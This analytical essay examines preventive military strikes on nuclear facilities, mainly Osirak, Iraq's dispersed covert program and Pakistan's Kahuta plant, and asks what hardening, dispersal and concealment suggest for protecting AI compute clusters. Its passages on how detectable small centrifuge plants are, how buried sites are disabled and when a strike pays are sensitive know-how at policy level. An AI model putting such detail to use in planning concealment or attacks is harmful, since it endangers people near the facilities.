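# Hardened and exposed nuclear facilities: when preventive attacks came, and what that suggests for AI clusters

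## What preventive attack is, and what hardening, dispersal and concealment can do

A preventive attack is one a state makes to stop a rival from gaining a capability later, when the rival is not about to attack. States have made several such attacks on nuclear programs. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway during the Second World War. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants in Iran. Governments have also planned many raids that they never carried out. Some of the sites attacked were in the open, while Iran's Fordow plant was under some 300 feet of mountain. Whether such protection makes an attack less likely now also matters for AI clusters, the large groups of AI chips, with their power and cooling, on which companies train and run advanced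 models. Attackers hit data centers in the Gulf in 2026, and the nuclear cases are one of the few long records that can help us think about attacks on AI clusters.

### Prevention and preemption

A preemptive attack, unlike a preventive one, responds to an attack that the enemy is about to launch. Patrick Sullivan, who directs the Modern War Institute at West Point, explains that other governments tend to accept preemption as self-defense because no state has to wait for an attack it can see coming. A preventive attacker usually still has sanctions, inspections or talks available, and others will hold that against it. A preventive attack may also leave the attacker less safe in the long run even if the raid itself succeeds, which Sullivan, borrowing from the political scientist Scott Silverstone, calls the "preventive war paradox." His example is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein put far more money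 and scientists into nuclear work after the Osirak reactor was destroyed.

An attacker trying to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons can hardly avoid acting early, because once the rival has a bomb, a failed raid risks a nuclear reply. The attacker could wait for "breakout," when the rival is weeks or months from having enough weapons-grade material to test a weapon, but intelligence agencies are seldom certain enough to time a strike to that moment. Sullivan doubts that a clear tipping point exists and expects governments to err on the side of caution and strike sooner. Past practice fits this, as Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer observed in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that states had aimed at enemies they suspected of developing a weapons option, rather than at enemies on the threshold of a weapon.

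### Two routes to bomb material

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is producing the material that explodes. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, describe two ways to do it. A state can run a reactor, which turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium chemically in a reprocessing plant. Or it can enrich uranium, raising the share of uranium-235 from the 0.7 percent found in nature to a few percent for reactor fuel, or to roughly 90 percent for weapons. Most of the enrichment work is done at low concentrations, so uranium at 60 percent needs little more work to reach weapons grade.

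States now usually enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. A centrifuge is a hollow tube that spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link many in cascades. Even early designs need only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons grade.

A small centrifuge plant is hard to detect. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) estimates that a plant making 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year, about one bomb's worth, needs 1,000 centrifuges, 200 kilowatts and 500 square meters of floor. Wood and colleagues compare the power use per square meter to that of a food services building, which is too low for infrared cameras to pick out. The pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so leaks go inward and almost nothing escapes for sensors to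 detect. Habib calculated that the motors' magnetic fields could be detected from 0.5 to 3 kilometers away if the motors were bare, but from a few hundred meters at most if they were enclosed in a centimeter of aluminum. Searchers would therefore already have to know roughly where to look. An opposition group publicly revealed Iran's Natanz plant.

A reactor is hard to hide because it gives off so much heat. As a rule of thumb, a reactor yields about a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so making a bomb's worth in a year takes some 20 megawatts or more. That is a hundred times the power of Habib's centrifuge plant, and the operators must carry the heat away through a river intake, a cooling tower or something similar. The Soviet Union put plutonium reactors inside a Siberian mountain and cooled them with river water, but few states could afford to copy that.

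Libya moved its centrifuges to a new site in 2002 because it feared a strike, but a reactor cannot be moved. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, cites Libya's move in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. He adds that attacks tend to come before a reactor starts operating, because bombing a working one can scatter radioactive material. The builder of an exposed reactor therefore knows when the dangerous period will end.

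Centrifuge enrichment is easy to hide but hard to master. By Fuhrmann's count, 18 countries have tried to develop it and seven have succeeded, taking an average of ten years to reach a first demonstration plant and fifteen to reach a large one.

### What each kind of protection costs

An exposed site is a facility above ground and in a known location, even if it has air defenses. Its owner can reduce that exposure by hardening, dispersing or concealing it.

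Hardening uses burial, reinforced concrete or protected entrances to make a site physically hard to destroy. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) calls an underground structure deep when at least 20 meters of soil or rock cover the roof of its working space, and shallow when there is less. One missile tunnel it describes had 120 meters of cover, two entrances, and blast doors of steel-lined concrete a meter thick. Builders of deep sites usually add spare ventilation, power and communications. Deep construction takes money and years of digging that satellites can watch, but it reduces the number of states able to attack the site. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, only the American B-2 bomber can carry the GBU-57, the 30,000-pound US bomb built to reach deeply buried targets.

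Rock does not protect the power and air that a buried site draws from outside. Functional defeat means disabling such a site by cutting off its entrances, power or air without destroying its halls. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the US Air Force's research laboratory asked industry for ways to do this to a tunnel complex in a granite mountain, with two portals and 60 meters of rock over each. In the magazine's *The Threats Go Deep*, one of the people working on the problem said the aim was to put a site out of action "for a period of time but not forever." So an attacker can often gain from striking a site it cannot destroy, if it will settle for delay.

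Dispersal spreads a program over many sites so that no single strike can stop it. Each added site lowers the attacker's chance of destroying them all. For example, if a raid had a hypothetical 80 percent chance of destroying any one site, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of destroying all five sites in a five-site program would be about one in three.

Much depends on whether the program has a choke point, a facility or material without which it stops. The Norwegian plant mattered because the Allies thought it was the choke point of the German bomb effort. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iraq and Syria each had one main choke point when Israel struck, but lists six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy. Dispersal requires duplicate equipment and shipments between sites, spreads experts thinly, and may still leave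 a choke point. For example, destroying one conversion plant could stop ten enrichment halls that all get their gas from it.

Concealment hides a site's existence or its purpose. It takes little extra construction, but the builder has to stay small, keep suppliers and workers quiet, and break its duty to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, which makes discovery look like guilt. Suspicion can provoke an attack even when there is nothing to discover. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) built a formal model in which peace holds if rivals can see each other's military investments perfectly, because the threat of preventive war is enough to deter them. Where investments can stay hidden, a rival may strike without conclusive evidence. Fuhrmann argues in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that doubt can also discourage an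 attack, because an attacker who cannot rule out secret plants has less reason to think that bombing the known ones will help. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how much the attacker already fears the program.

Builders can also combine these methods or switch between them, including when they rebuild a program after an attack, which is called reconstitution. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, a think tank, expected that after a strike Iran might put small plants in residential areas or industrial parks, or more likely build deep underground.

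### Deterred, delayed or invited

People make three different claims about what protection does to the chance of attack, and each would leave its own traces.

If protection deters, a rival that knows about a site and badly wants it gone should leave it alone, and its officials should give the site's depth or the program's spread as a reason. The absence of an attack is not enough evidence, since fear of a wider war or a diplomatic deal could explain it equally well. Experts' belief that a strike would fail is not enough either. Dolzikova and Savill (2024) judged Iran's program too dispersed, too hardened and too rich in expertise for limited strikes to eliminate, but it was attacked fourteen months later.

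If protection delays attacks, there should be a long gap between discovery and attack, during which the rival tries sabotage or develops better bombs. Some delay would occur even without protection. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a rival that watches a program and holds off until a nuclear weapon seems imminent. Attributing a delay to protection therefore requires evidence that the attacker was working on ways to get past the protection. A delayed attack also looks the same as a deterred one until it happens, so any verdict on a site that nobody has bombed yet is provisional.

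If protection invites attack, we would expect strikes to come during construction, or leaders to cite a site's burial or secrecy as evidence of its purpose. In 2011 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, argued for acting quickly. The Washington Institute quotes him as warning that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" by spreading its program over more sites, and that in perhaps nine months nobody would be able to do anything practical about it. Israel did not strike in that period, so such warnings are weak evidence that protection invites attack unless a strike follows.

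### When a strike pays

A simple rule helps show how the same tunnel could have any of these effects. A strike is worthwhile to the attacker when the expected years of delay, multiplied by the value of a year, exceed the harm the attacker expects to suffer from it, including lost aircraft, retaliation and diplomatic damage. The value of a year is the most harm the attacker would accept for one more year without a rival's bomb. The numbers below are invented.

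| Site | Expected delay (years) | Value of a year | Gain | Cost | Does a strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 5 | 10 | 50 | 30 | Yes, by 20 |
| Buried | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | No, short by 10 |
| Buried, and read as proof of weapons intent | 2 | 20 | 40 | 30 | Yes, by 10 |

With a year worth 10, burial deters. It cuts the expected delay below three years, the point at which the attacker breaks even.

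Now suppose the site is still exposed but the rival has begun to dig. The attacker could strike today and come out 20 ahead. Another year of talks could win the same five years at no cost, a gain of 50. Suppose the talks have a one in five chance of success, and ignore any progress the program makes meanwhile. If the site will stay exposed, the attacker can still bomb it should the talks fail, so waiting is worth 0.2 × 50 plus 0.8 × 20, or 26, which is better than striking now. If the site will be underground within the year, a strike after failed talks would no longer be worthwhile. Waiting is then worth only 0.2 × 50, or 10, so the attacker does better to bomb now, unless the talks have a better than two in five chance of success. The digging has brought the attack forward before adding any protection. A builder who can dig quickly or in secret avoids most of this danger.

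The last row of the table depends on how likely the attacker thinks it is that the rival means to build a bomb. Suppose a year of facing a nuclear-armed rival would do the attacker 25 units of harm, and the attacker puts that likelihood at 40 percent. A year of delay is then worth 10. For it to be worth 20, the attacker has to become 80 percent sure. By Bayes' rule, seeing a tunnel justifies that jump only if a state seeking a bomb is six times as likely to dig as a state with a peaceful program. Attacking the buried site already breaks even at 60 percent, which takes a ratio of 2.25. A government with a peaceful plant and a neighbor that bombs nuclear plants also has a good reason to dig, so burial should be weaker evidence of a weapons program in the places where it is most common, though attackers may not reason so carefully.

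Much of the delay from an attack depends on the program, although the rule treats it as a property of the site. Braut-Hegghammer argues that a state with only a few early facilities may find rebuilding too expensive or fail to find suppliers, while one that has mastered the whole fuel cycle can rebuild quickly and may now want a bomb more. An attack could even be expected to bring a bomb sooner. Mature programs are also the ones with many sites and deep halls, so it is hard to say whether a setback was short because the halls were deep or because the engineers could rebuild quickly.

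### Few cases, and owners who chose

There are too few cases to separate the effect of burial from the effects of hostility, regime and military reach. Braut-Hegghammer counted only three discriminate attacks on nuclear infrastructure up to 2011: Norway, Osirak and the Syrian reactor. A database by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, which Fuhrmann describes in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, lists 18 cases from 1942 to 2000 in which states seriously considered a preventive attack on nuclear plants.

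States also choose which sites to protect, and the governments that expect to be bombed are the ones that bury their facilities. According to a 2024 NDU Press review, Vipin Narang's theory of how countries pursue the bomb treats vulnerability to outside intervention as one factor in whether a state sprints openly or hides its program. Buried sites might therefore be attacked more often than exposed ones even if burial made every one of them safer, much as people who wear body armor get shot at more than people who do not. Concealment skews the record in the opposite direction, since a plant that no rival ever found does not appear in it.

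## Osirak: an exposed reactor bombed in 1981, and the hidden program that followed

Iraq allows an unusually close comparison of exposed and hidden nuclear sites because Saddam Hussein tried both within a decade. Until June 1981, his hopes of a bomb depended on Osirak, an above-ground, French-built reactor about ten miles outside Baghdad. After Israeli aircraft destroyed it, his scientists turned to enriching uranium in secret at several sites, some of which American bombers missed in the Gulf War of 1991. People still disagree about whether the Israeli raid kept Saddam from getting a nuclear weapon or made him try harder.

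### The reactor France sold

According to the political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Iraq began to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971 because it feared an Israeli arsenal. Around the end of 1974, Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor, whose core would sit in a pool of ordinary water, and a much smaller training reactor.

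Saddam, then vice president, said publicly in September 1975 that the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon." Between 1978 and 1981, he repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel, as Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, recounts in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. There is little doubt that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons, but much more about whether this reactor could have given them to him.

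Reactors make plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The rule of thumb of one gram per megawatt-day assumes fuel that is mostly uranium-238. Equipment attached to Osirak would have limited it to about 40 megawatts, and even at that power the rule implies more than 10 kilograms of plutonium in a year of steady operation. But the French fuel was 93 percent uranium-235 and contained very little uranium-238 to convert. To make plutonium in quantity, Iraqi engineers would have had to add uranium to the core, surround the core with it, or irradiate it in a hall below the reactor. Estimates of what they could have made differ by a factor of 25. The highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who defended the Israeli raid in a 2004 article.

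| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 2 to 3 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA, 1983, without a blanket | 1 kg | 5 years |
| CIA, 1983, with a blanket | 10 kg | 6 months |

Five kilograms is enough only for the most sophisticated type of bomb, which Iraq may not have been able to build, so it would probably have had to wait longer. The Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to accumulate enough for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

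### Who would have noticed

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from building nuclear weapons and required it to accept IAEA inspections. It also agreed to let French personnel manage the reactor through 1989. Inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks, and cameras were to monitor the core between visits. France promised to withhold fuel if it found signs of misuse.

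According to Reiter, diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods, weighing up to 20 kilograms each, in and out of the pool about 1,200 times. Iraqi operators would also have had to rearrange the core, falsify the records and explain why the reactor was using so much fuel. The CIA concluded in 1983 that Iraq could hardly build a blanket without the French or the IAEA detecting it.

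Defenders of the raid had some grounds for doubting these safeguards. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told Congress that nobody had arranged for cameras at the reactor. Reiter replies that the agency had not yet drawn up its detailed inspection plan because the reactor was not yet running, and that the plan would very likely have included cameras. Iraq also kept inspectors out for several months in 1980, saying war damage had made the building unsafe, though some French technicians stayed and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later left the country, told CNN (2003) that the French had laughed when he said Iraq had only three nuclear physicists to use a second, much larger reactor. If France did not care what Iraq was planning, its technicians would have been a weaker safeguard than Reiter assumes. But France had refused to sell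 Iraq the reactor it wanted, which suggests that it did care.

The fuel was another risk because it was already weapons grade. In the late 1970s, France tried to substitute a new fuel called Caramel, which it eventually enriched to only 7 percent. Iraq refused, and in 1980 France sent about 12 kilograms of the original fuel, roughly half of what a simple bomb needs. Six months after the raid, France decided to supply only Caramel to any rebuilt reactor. Reiter thinks France might have insisted on this without the raid, but the timing makes that hard to test.

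### Two raids in nine months

Iran attacked the nuclear complex first, in September 1980, at the start of the Iran-Iraq War. Its aircraft also struck a power station. The news site FlaglerLive reports that Baghdad lost electricity for several days, but that the CIA judged the raid to have hit "only secondary buildings" at the nuclear site. Iran found the exposed site without difficulty but failed to destroy the reactor.

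Israel had meanwhile spent years trying to stop the project by other means. It pressed France to cancel the sale and, when that failed, leaked alarming accounts of the reactor to the press. In April 1979, explosions that Reiter attributes to Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores as they awaited shipment in southern France. Three scientists working on Osirak were also killed. None of this stopped the project, although Ramberg thinks destroying the core would have delayed the reactor by years.

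Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued for bombing the reactor at a meeting of his security cabinet on October 14, 1980. His deputy, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that a strike would succeed, and they expected serious political damage. Begin answered that there would be "no other Holocaust in this century," and he prevailed.

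On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s escorted by six F-15s crossed Jordanian and Saudi airspace and dropped 16 bombs on the reactor in less than two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and Israel lost no aircraft. Eisenstadt (2004) argues in *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action* that the raid was harder than it looked, because the F-16s were close to the limit of their range and would have lacked the fuel to fight if intercepted. Most governments condemned the raid, but Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little in return. In 1991, it fired missiles at Israel's reactor at Dimona, without success.

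Israel struck when it did mainly because the reactor was about to start. The fuel had arrived, but operators had not yet loaded it. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel argued that bombing the reactor once its chain reaction had begun could cause a meltdown. The French and Iraqi construction schedule therefore set Israel's deadline. Even on Israel's own estimate, Iraq would have needed to run the reactor for more than half a year to make enough plutonium for a weapon, and then more time to separate the plutonium and build the weapon.

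Politics may also have influenced the date, since Israelis voted about three weeks after the strike. Ford (2004), in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis based partly on interviews in Israel, concludes that the strike brought domestic benefits at a critical time.

### Iraq goes underground

Iraq's nuclear program was in poor shape when Israel bombed Osirak in 1981. Saddam had jailed two of his leading scientists, Hussain al-Shahristani and Jafar Dhia Jafar, and the war with Iran was draining the budget. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Jafar and others after 2003, called the effort "both directionless and disorganized."

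Saddam released Jafar in September 1981 and told him that Iraq would build a nuclear weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded him not to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, reportedly saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins, and outsiders could conclude that Iraq's nuclear ambitions had ended. Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay for a new reactor, but France never rebuilt Osirak. In 1985 Iraq began designing its own secret plutonium reactor under the name Project 182. It dropped the project around 1988, while the work was still theoretical.

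Most of the effort went into enriching uranium. Jafar's teams worked on electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter ones follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. The machines, called calutrons, are slow and use a great deal of electricity. The IAEA later reported that Iraq had also worked on a chemical process to supply the calutrons with slightly enriched uranium, which would raise their output. Other engineers worked on centrifuges, using technology from West Germany.

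Iraq spread this work across several sites. It had calutron sites at Tuwaitha (the complex where Osirak had stood), Tarmiya and Sharqat, a centrifuge factory at Furat, and weapons sites at Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise industrial buildings, block heat that reconnaissance might detect, and fit walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repair.

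By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar estimated that the centrifuges would be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough material for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have enough for two bombs by 1995 and for about three a year from 1997.

After invading Kuwait that month, Iraq also tried a faster route to a bomb. It planned to take the reactor fuel it held under IAEA supervision, enrich part of it to weapons grade with about 50 centrifuges, and combine it with the 12 kilograms of fuel that France had sent for Osirak. Some UN inspectors thought this might have produced a crude device by mid-1991, though Reiter points out that the Iraqis had not yet built the centrifuges or solved several bomb design problems. The Israeli raid had left the French fuel untouched. If the reactor had run for years,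 that fuel would have become highly radioactive and much harder to use.

### Four hundred scientists and seven thousand

Writers who think the raid backfired often say that Iraq's program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterward. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, repeating these figures from Reiter. Reiter's footnote cites a memoir by Jafar and a television interview with Hamza.

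Hamza gave the interview to CNN in February 2003, when he was also calling for an American invasion of Iraq. He said that the program had 400 "scientists and technologists" when Israel struck and that "we became 7,000 with a $10 billion investment," but he gave no year for the larger numbers. The $400 million was money Iraq had already invested, while the $10 billion seems to be the cost of the whole secret program, so the two are not annual budgets and can't be compared directly.

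Hamza is also a disputed witness. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who defected in 1995, called him a "professional liar," and Albright, who had written an article with him, came to think he exaggerated his experiences. Richard Perle and James Woolsey, both former senior US officials, defended him. His figures vary. History News Network cites his estimate of 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years of the raid, while Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*, put the number at 5,000. Hamza's testimony also supports different conclusions. In the CNN interview he said that Iraq was going to have a bomb by 1990 "anyway," and a moment later that Osirak would have made much less plutonium than the Israelis feared.

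Jafar's memoir and the sites themselves support the claim that the program grew severalfold, but the exact ratio is unreliable. Some of the growth may also have come from the war with Iran and from the choice of calutrons, which need far more people and equipment than a research reactor.

### What the bombers missed in 1991

The Gulf War tested whether a dispersed, hidden program could survive a much larger air attack than Israel's. By the usual count, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began in January 1991, and inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

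Even Tuwaitha, the site everyone knew about, was difficult to destroy. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an audit by GAO, Congress's investigative office, reports that 56 F-16s attacked the complex with unguided bombs on the third day of the war. The US Air Force considered that mission a failure but later strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft successful. An Air Force account released by the U.S. Department of Defense (1996) describes clouds and Iraqi smoke generators hiding the complex during another F-16 raid, and quotes an officer who thought it "probably the most heavily defended place in Baghdad."

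Disguise protected other sites better than guns did. A Pentagon spokesman said after the war that American planners had left the Furat centrifuge factory alone because they took it for a general industrial plant (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Aircraft did bomb another site, Al Atheer. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) listed parts of the program that outsiders had not known about before the war, including calutron parts that inspectors had still not found and machine tools that Iraqis had removed from buildings to evade inspectors. The pattern was the same for chemical weapons. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* (1997) reports that UN inspectors had to investigate far more suspected chemical sites than the United States had originally suspected or attacked.

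The cease-fire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons program, and the IAEA sent inspectors to find and dismantle what the bombing had left. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate counted 573 inspections by 34 teams between May 1991 and July 1997 (*Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687*, 1997). According to the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors destroyed buildings and equipment at Tuwaitha, Tarmiya, Sharqat, Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa. Iraq kept understating what it had done, but according to a 1997 report to the UN Security Council, more than 40 joint inspections since 1996, at sites with relevant equipment, had found no sign of prohibited work.

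Dispersal and concealment therefore gave Iraq much of the protection it wanted from air attack. They did not help once Iraq had lost a war and had to admit foreign inspectors. Saddam caused that war by invading Kuwait, when his own scientists expected to need at least three more years.

### Did the raid buy time?

Estimates of how long the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program vary widely. In 2002 Ehud Barak said as many as 15 years, while Ford estimated at least five to ten and Eisenstadt several. Dany Shoham, a former Israeli intelligence analyst, claims in the BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) that the raid set Iraq back by decades, and notes that Iraq never got a bomb. But the political scientist Richard Betts, quoted in New Statesman, wrote in 2006 that there was no evidence of any delay and that the raid may have sped the program up.

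Tamsett gives the fullest argument for the raid. He thinks it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, which failed because of problems with supply, science and engineering, and which used up resources that could have gone into secret plutonium reactors. Part of his case is hard to dispute, since France declined to rebuild the reactor and Iraq had no bomb in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer, usually counted as a critic of the raid, accepts that enrichment was the harder and slower route. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the raid had mixed effects, because it set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, and ten years later Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability despite gross inefficiency.

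Reiter disputes that Osirak gave Iraq a plutonium route to a bomb, because he thinks inspectors would have caught any diversion and France would then have stopped supplying fuel. He also argues that Iraq could not have had a bomb by 1991 even with Osirak, because its scientists had not yet mastered the explosive lenses or the neutron source that a weapon needs. The raid may have made it easier to build Project 182, a planned secret plutonium reactor that was to use pumps, heat exchangers and generators from the wreck of Osirak.

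Both sides draw on a CIA report of June 1983. Tamsett quotes its statement that Iraq's weapons program depended critically on getting a reactor from abroad. Reiter answers that the statement concerns only the plutonium route, and the report's doubts about hiding a uranium blanket support him. The Iraqi memoirs mostly support the critics. Mahdi Obeidi, who worked on the centrifuges, describes faulty pipes at Osirak that would have cost about $25 million to repair. But Iraqi scientists writing after 2003 had reasons to play down their work before 1981. Imad Khadduri, another of these scientists, claims that the weapons program began only after the raid, which fits badly with what Saddam told his aides.

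Those conversations show what Saddam wanted, and the IAEA's findings show what he built afterward, but neither shows what he would have done with a working reactor and French technicians watching it. The best clue is probably the attempt to divert the French fuel in 1990, which suggests that inspections would not have stopped him once he was desperate enough. But he was facing a war by then, and openly diverting fuel would have ended his supply.

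The raid seems to have closed a slow route to a bomb that foreigners were monitoring and hastened a more productive secret one, though nobody can say by how much. Reiter allows that inspectors at Osirak might eventually have driven Iraq to a secret program anyway, though probably later. Shoham credits the raid with the fact that Iraq never got a bomb, but this leaves out the invasion of Kuwait and the years of inspections that followed.

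The raid also made Iraq harder to watch. A Belfer Center policy brief warns that such attacks can leave the attacker with a false sense of security, and Woodward writes that Israeli intelligence was convinced the 1981 strike had ended Saddam's program. Israel could not consider striking sites it did not know about, so the fact that nobody bombed the secret sites between 1981 and 1991 is not evidence that they deterred anyone.

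Ramberg allows that bombing can end a program when the country cannot rebuild, as in Syria after 2007, but Iraq could rebuild. Other governments learned from Iraq's experience. Eisenstadt and Reiter both name Iran among the states that then dispersed and hid their nuclear sites, and Ford expected later preventive strikes to delay programs less as a result. Pakistan, which was already building an enrichment plant at Kahuta, also had Osirak as a warning.

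## Kahuta: an enrichment plant that was never bombed

Nobody bombed Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, although it was about as exposed as Osirak and close to the border with India, which had already fought three wars with Pakistan. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto launched the project in July 1976, two years after India tested a nuclear device. He gave it to Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked at the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo. Khan answered only to Bhutto, according to *A leaf from history* in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

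Secrecy protected the plant at first. Yogesh Joshi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls it a massive intelligence failure that India did not learn of Khan's work until 1979. He argues that if India had known sooner, it could have used diplomatic or military pressure while its conventional superiority over Pakistan was unchallenged.

### A soft target near the border

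In September 1981, US intelligence agencies called the plant a "soft target" in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Indian Reactions to Nuclear Developments in Pakistan*. They thought it was especially vulnerable if it was running, because the shock of explosions would probably make the spinning centrifuges destroy themselves. They expected Pakistan to have so much trouble replacing the equipment that it probably could not make highly enriched uranium for several years. They were less sure about the damage to Pakistan's plants for separating plutonium, which had thick concrete shielding. It is unclear how much of Kahuta, if any, was underground at the time, but the agencies did not treat rock or soil as an obstacle.

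Pakistan's own air force chief, Anwar Shamim, was no more optimistic. In his memoirs, whose launch Dawn reported, he recalled that General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, asked him in 1979 how to defend Kahuta. Shamim told him that the site was indefensible because Indian aircraft could reach it from the border in three minutes, while his own fighters would need about eight. He advised Zia to buy modern aircraft and use them to threaten India's nuclear center at Trombay, on the edge of Bombay.

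Pakistan turned down the cheaper fighters that Washington offered in 1981 and held out for F-16s. It signed for 40 of them that December, six months after Israel used F-16s against Osirak, and the first three arrived in January 1983. Pakistan also put surface-to-air missiles around the Kahuta plant. Neo Network's *Documents reveal how India tracked Pakistan's nuclear device* cites an Indian diplomatic report from 1981 that mentions Crotale missiles there.

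In November 1984, CIA analysts judged that despite these defenses, Pakistan "could not blunt a massed Indian airstrike" because its command and communications were poor, according to India TV's *In 1984, IAF could have damaged Pakistan's major nuclear facilities*. They thought a fast surprise attack on Kahuta and a plutonium laboratory near Islamabad could keep Pakistan from producing nuclear weapons for several years.

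### What the records of the time show

In June 1981, after it had received Jaguar strike aircraft, the Indian Air Force studied whether it could raid Kahuta. According to Brookings' *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta*, W.P.S. Sidhu, the scholar who first described the study, wrote that it found India could "attack and neutralise" Kahuta but would probably start a full-blown war.

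US intelligence agencies were reporting much the same thing that summer. In July a senior Indian defense official said that India had contingency plans for a surprise attack in late 1981 but had not decided to carry one out. India would reportedly use border skirmishes to justify it. The agencies thought October or November would be the best time for an attack, and noticed that the Indian press was exaggerating border incidents. They still expected Prime Minister Indira Gandhi to wait and see for the next year or two.

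The danger seemed to return in 1984. That August, the CIA warned that an Indian strike was "a near-term possibility" and would probably lead to a Pakistani attack on Indian nuclear sites and then to full-scale war (Burr 2015, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*). The next month, American newspapers reported that the CIA had told senators that some of Gandhi's senior aides had urged her to bomb Kahuta. Administration officials told reporters that a strike was unlikely.

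The leak is some evidence that the advice was real. In early 1985 India arrested more than a dozen people for passing secrets to foreigners, and the prime minister's principal secretary resigned. In *Was This Intelligence Source Silenced by Media Exposure?*, Reed Irvine blamed the press for exposing the source. An Indian newspaper reported that the stories about Kahuta had first made the government suspicious.

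The records from 1981 and 1984 show that India had plans and that officials were recommending an attack, but not that Gandhi ordered one or that Israel was involved.

### Israel's part in the story

The claim about Israel comes mostly from people who spoke or wrote years later. Subramaniam Swamy, an Indian politician, said that Israel asked him in 1982 to find out whether India would let Israeli aircraft land and refuel for a raid on Kahuta. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), a US defense university paper, repeats his account and says that India refused. Swamy's account is firsthand, but it is one man's testimony about a single request.

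*Deception*, a 2007 book by the journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark, gives a much fuller account, part of which is summarized in Dawn's *Israel planned to hit Kahuta from India's Jamnagar base*. According to the book, Indian officers secretly visited Israel in February 1983 to buy equipment that could defeat Kahuta's air defenses. That autumn, Munir Ahmed Khan, the head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, warned his Indian counterpart, Raja Ramanna, that Pakistan would attack Trombay if India hit Kahuta, and India put its plans on hold. The book also says that Gandhi approved an Israeli-led raid in March 1984, and that India and Israel backed off after a warning from the US State Department. If this is right, the threat to Trombay interrupted the planning but did not end it.

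Fuhrmann likewise writes that Gandhi approved plans for a strike and that India called it off at the last minute. But Richard Barlow, a former CIA officer, said in 2025 that she had refused to approve the joint plan (Business Today, *Ex-CIA officer confirms Indira Gandhi blocked India-Israel strike on Pak nuke site*, 2025). These accounts conflict, although she may have approved preparations and refused the raid itself.

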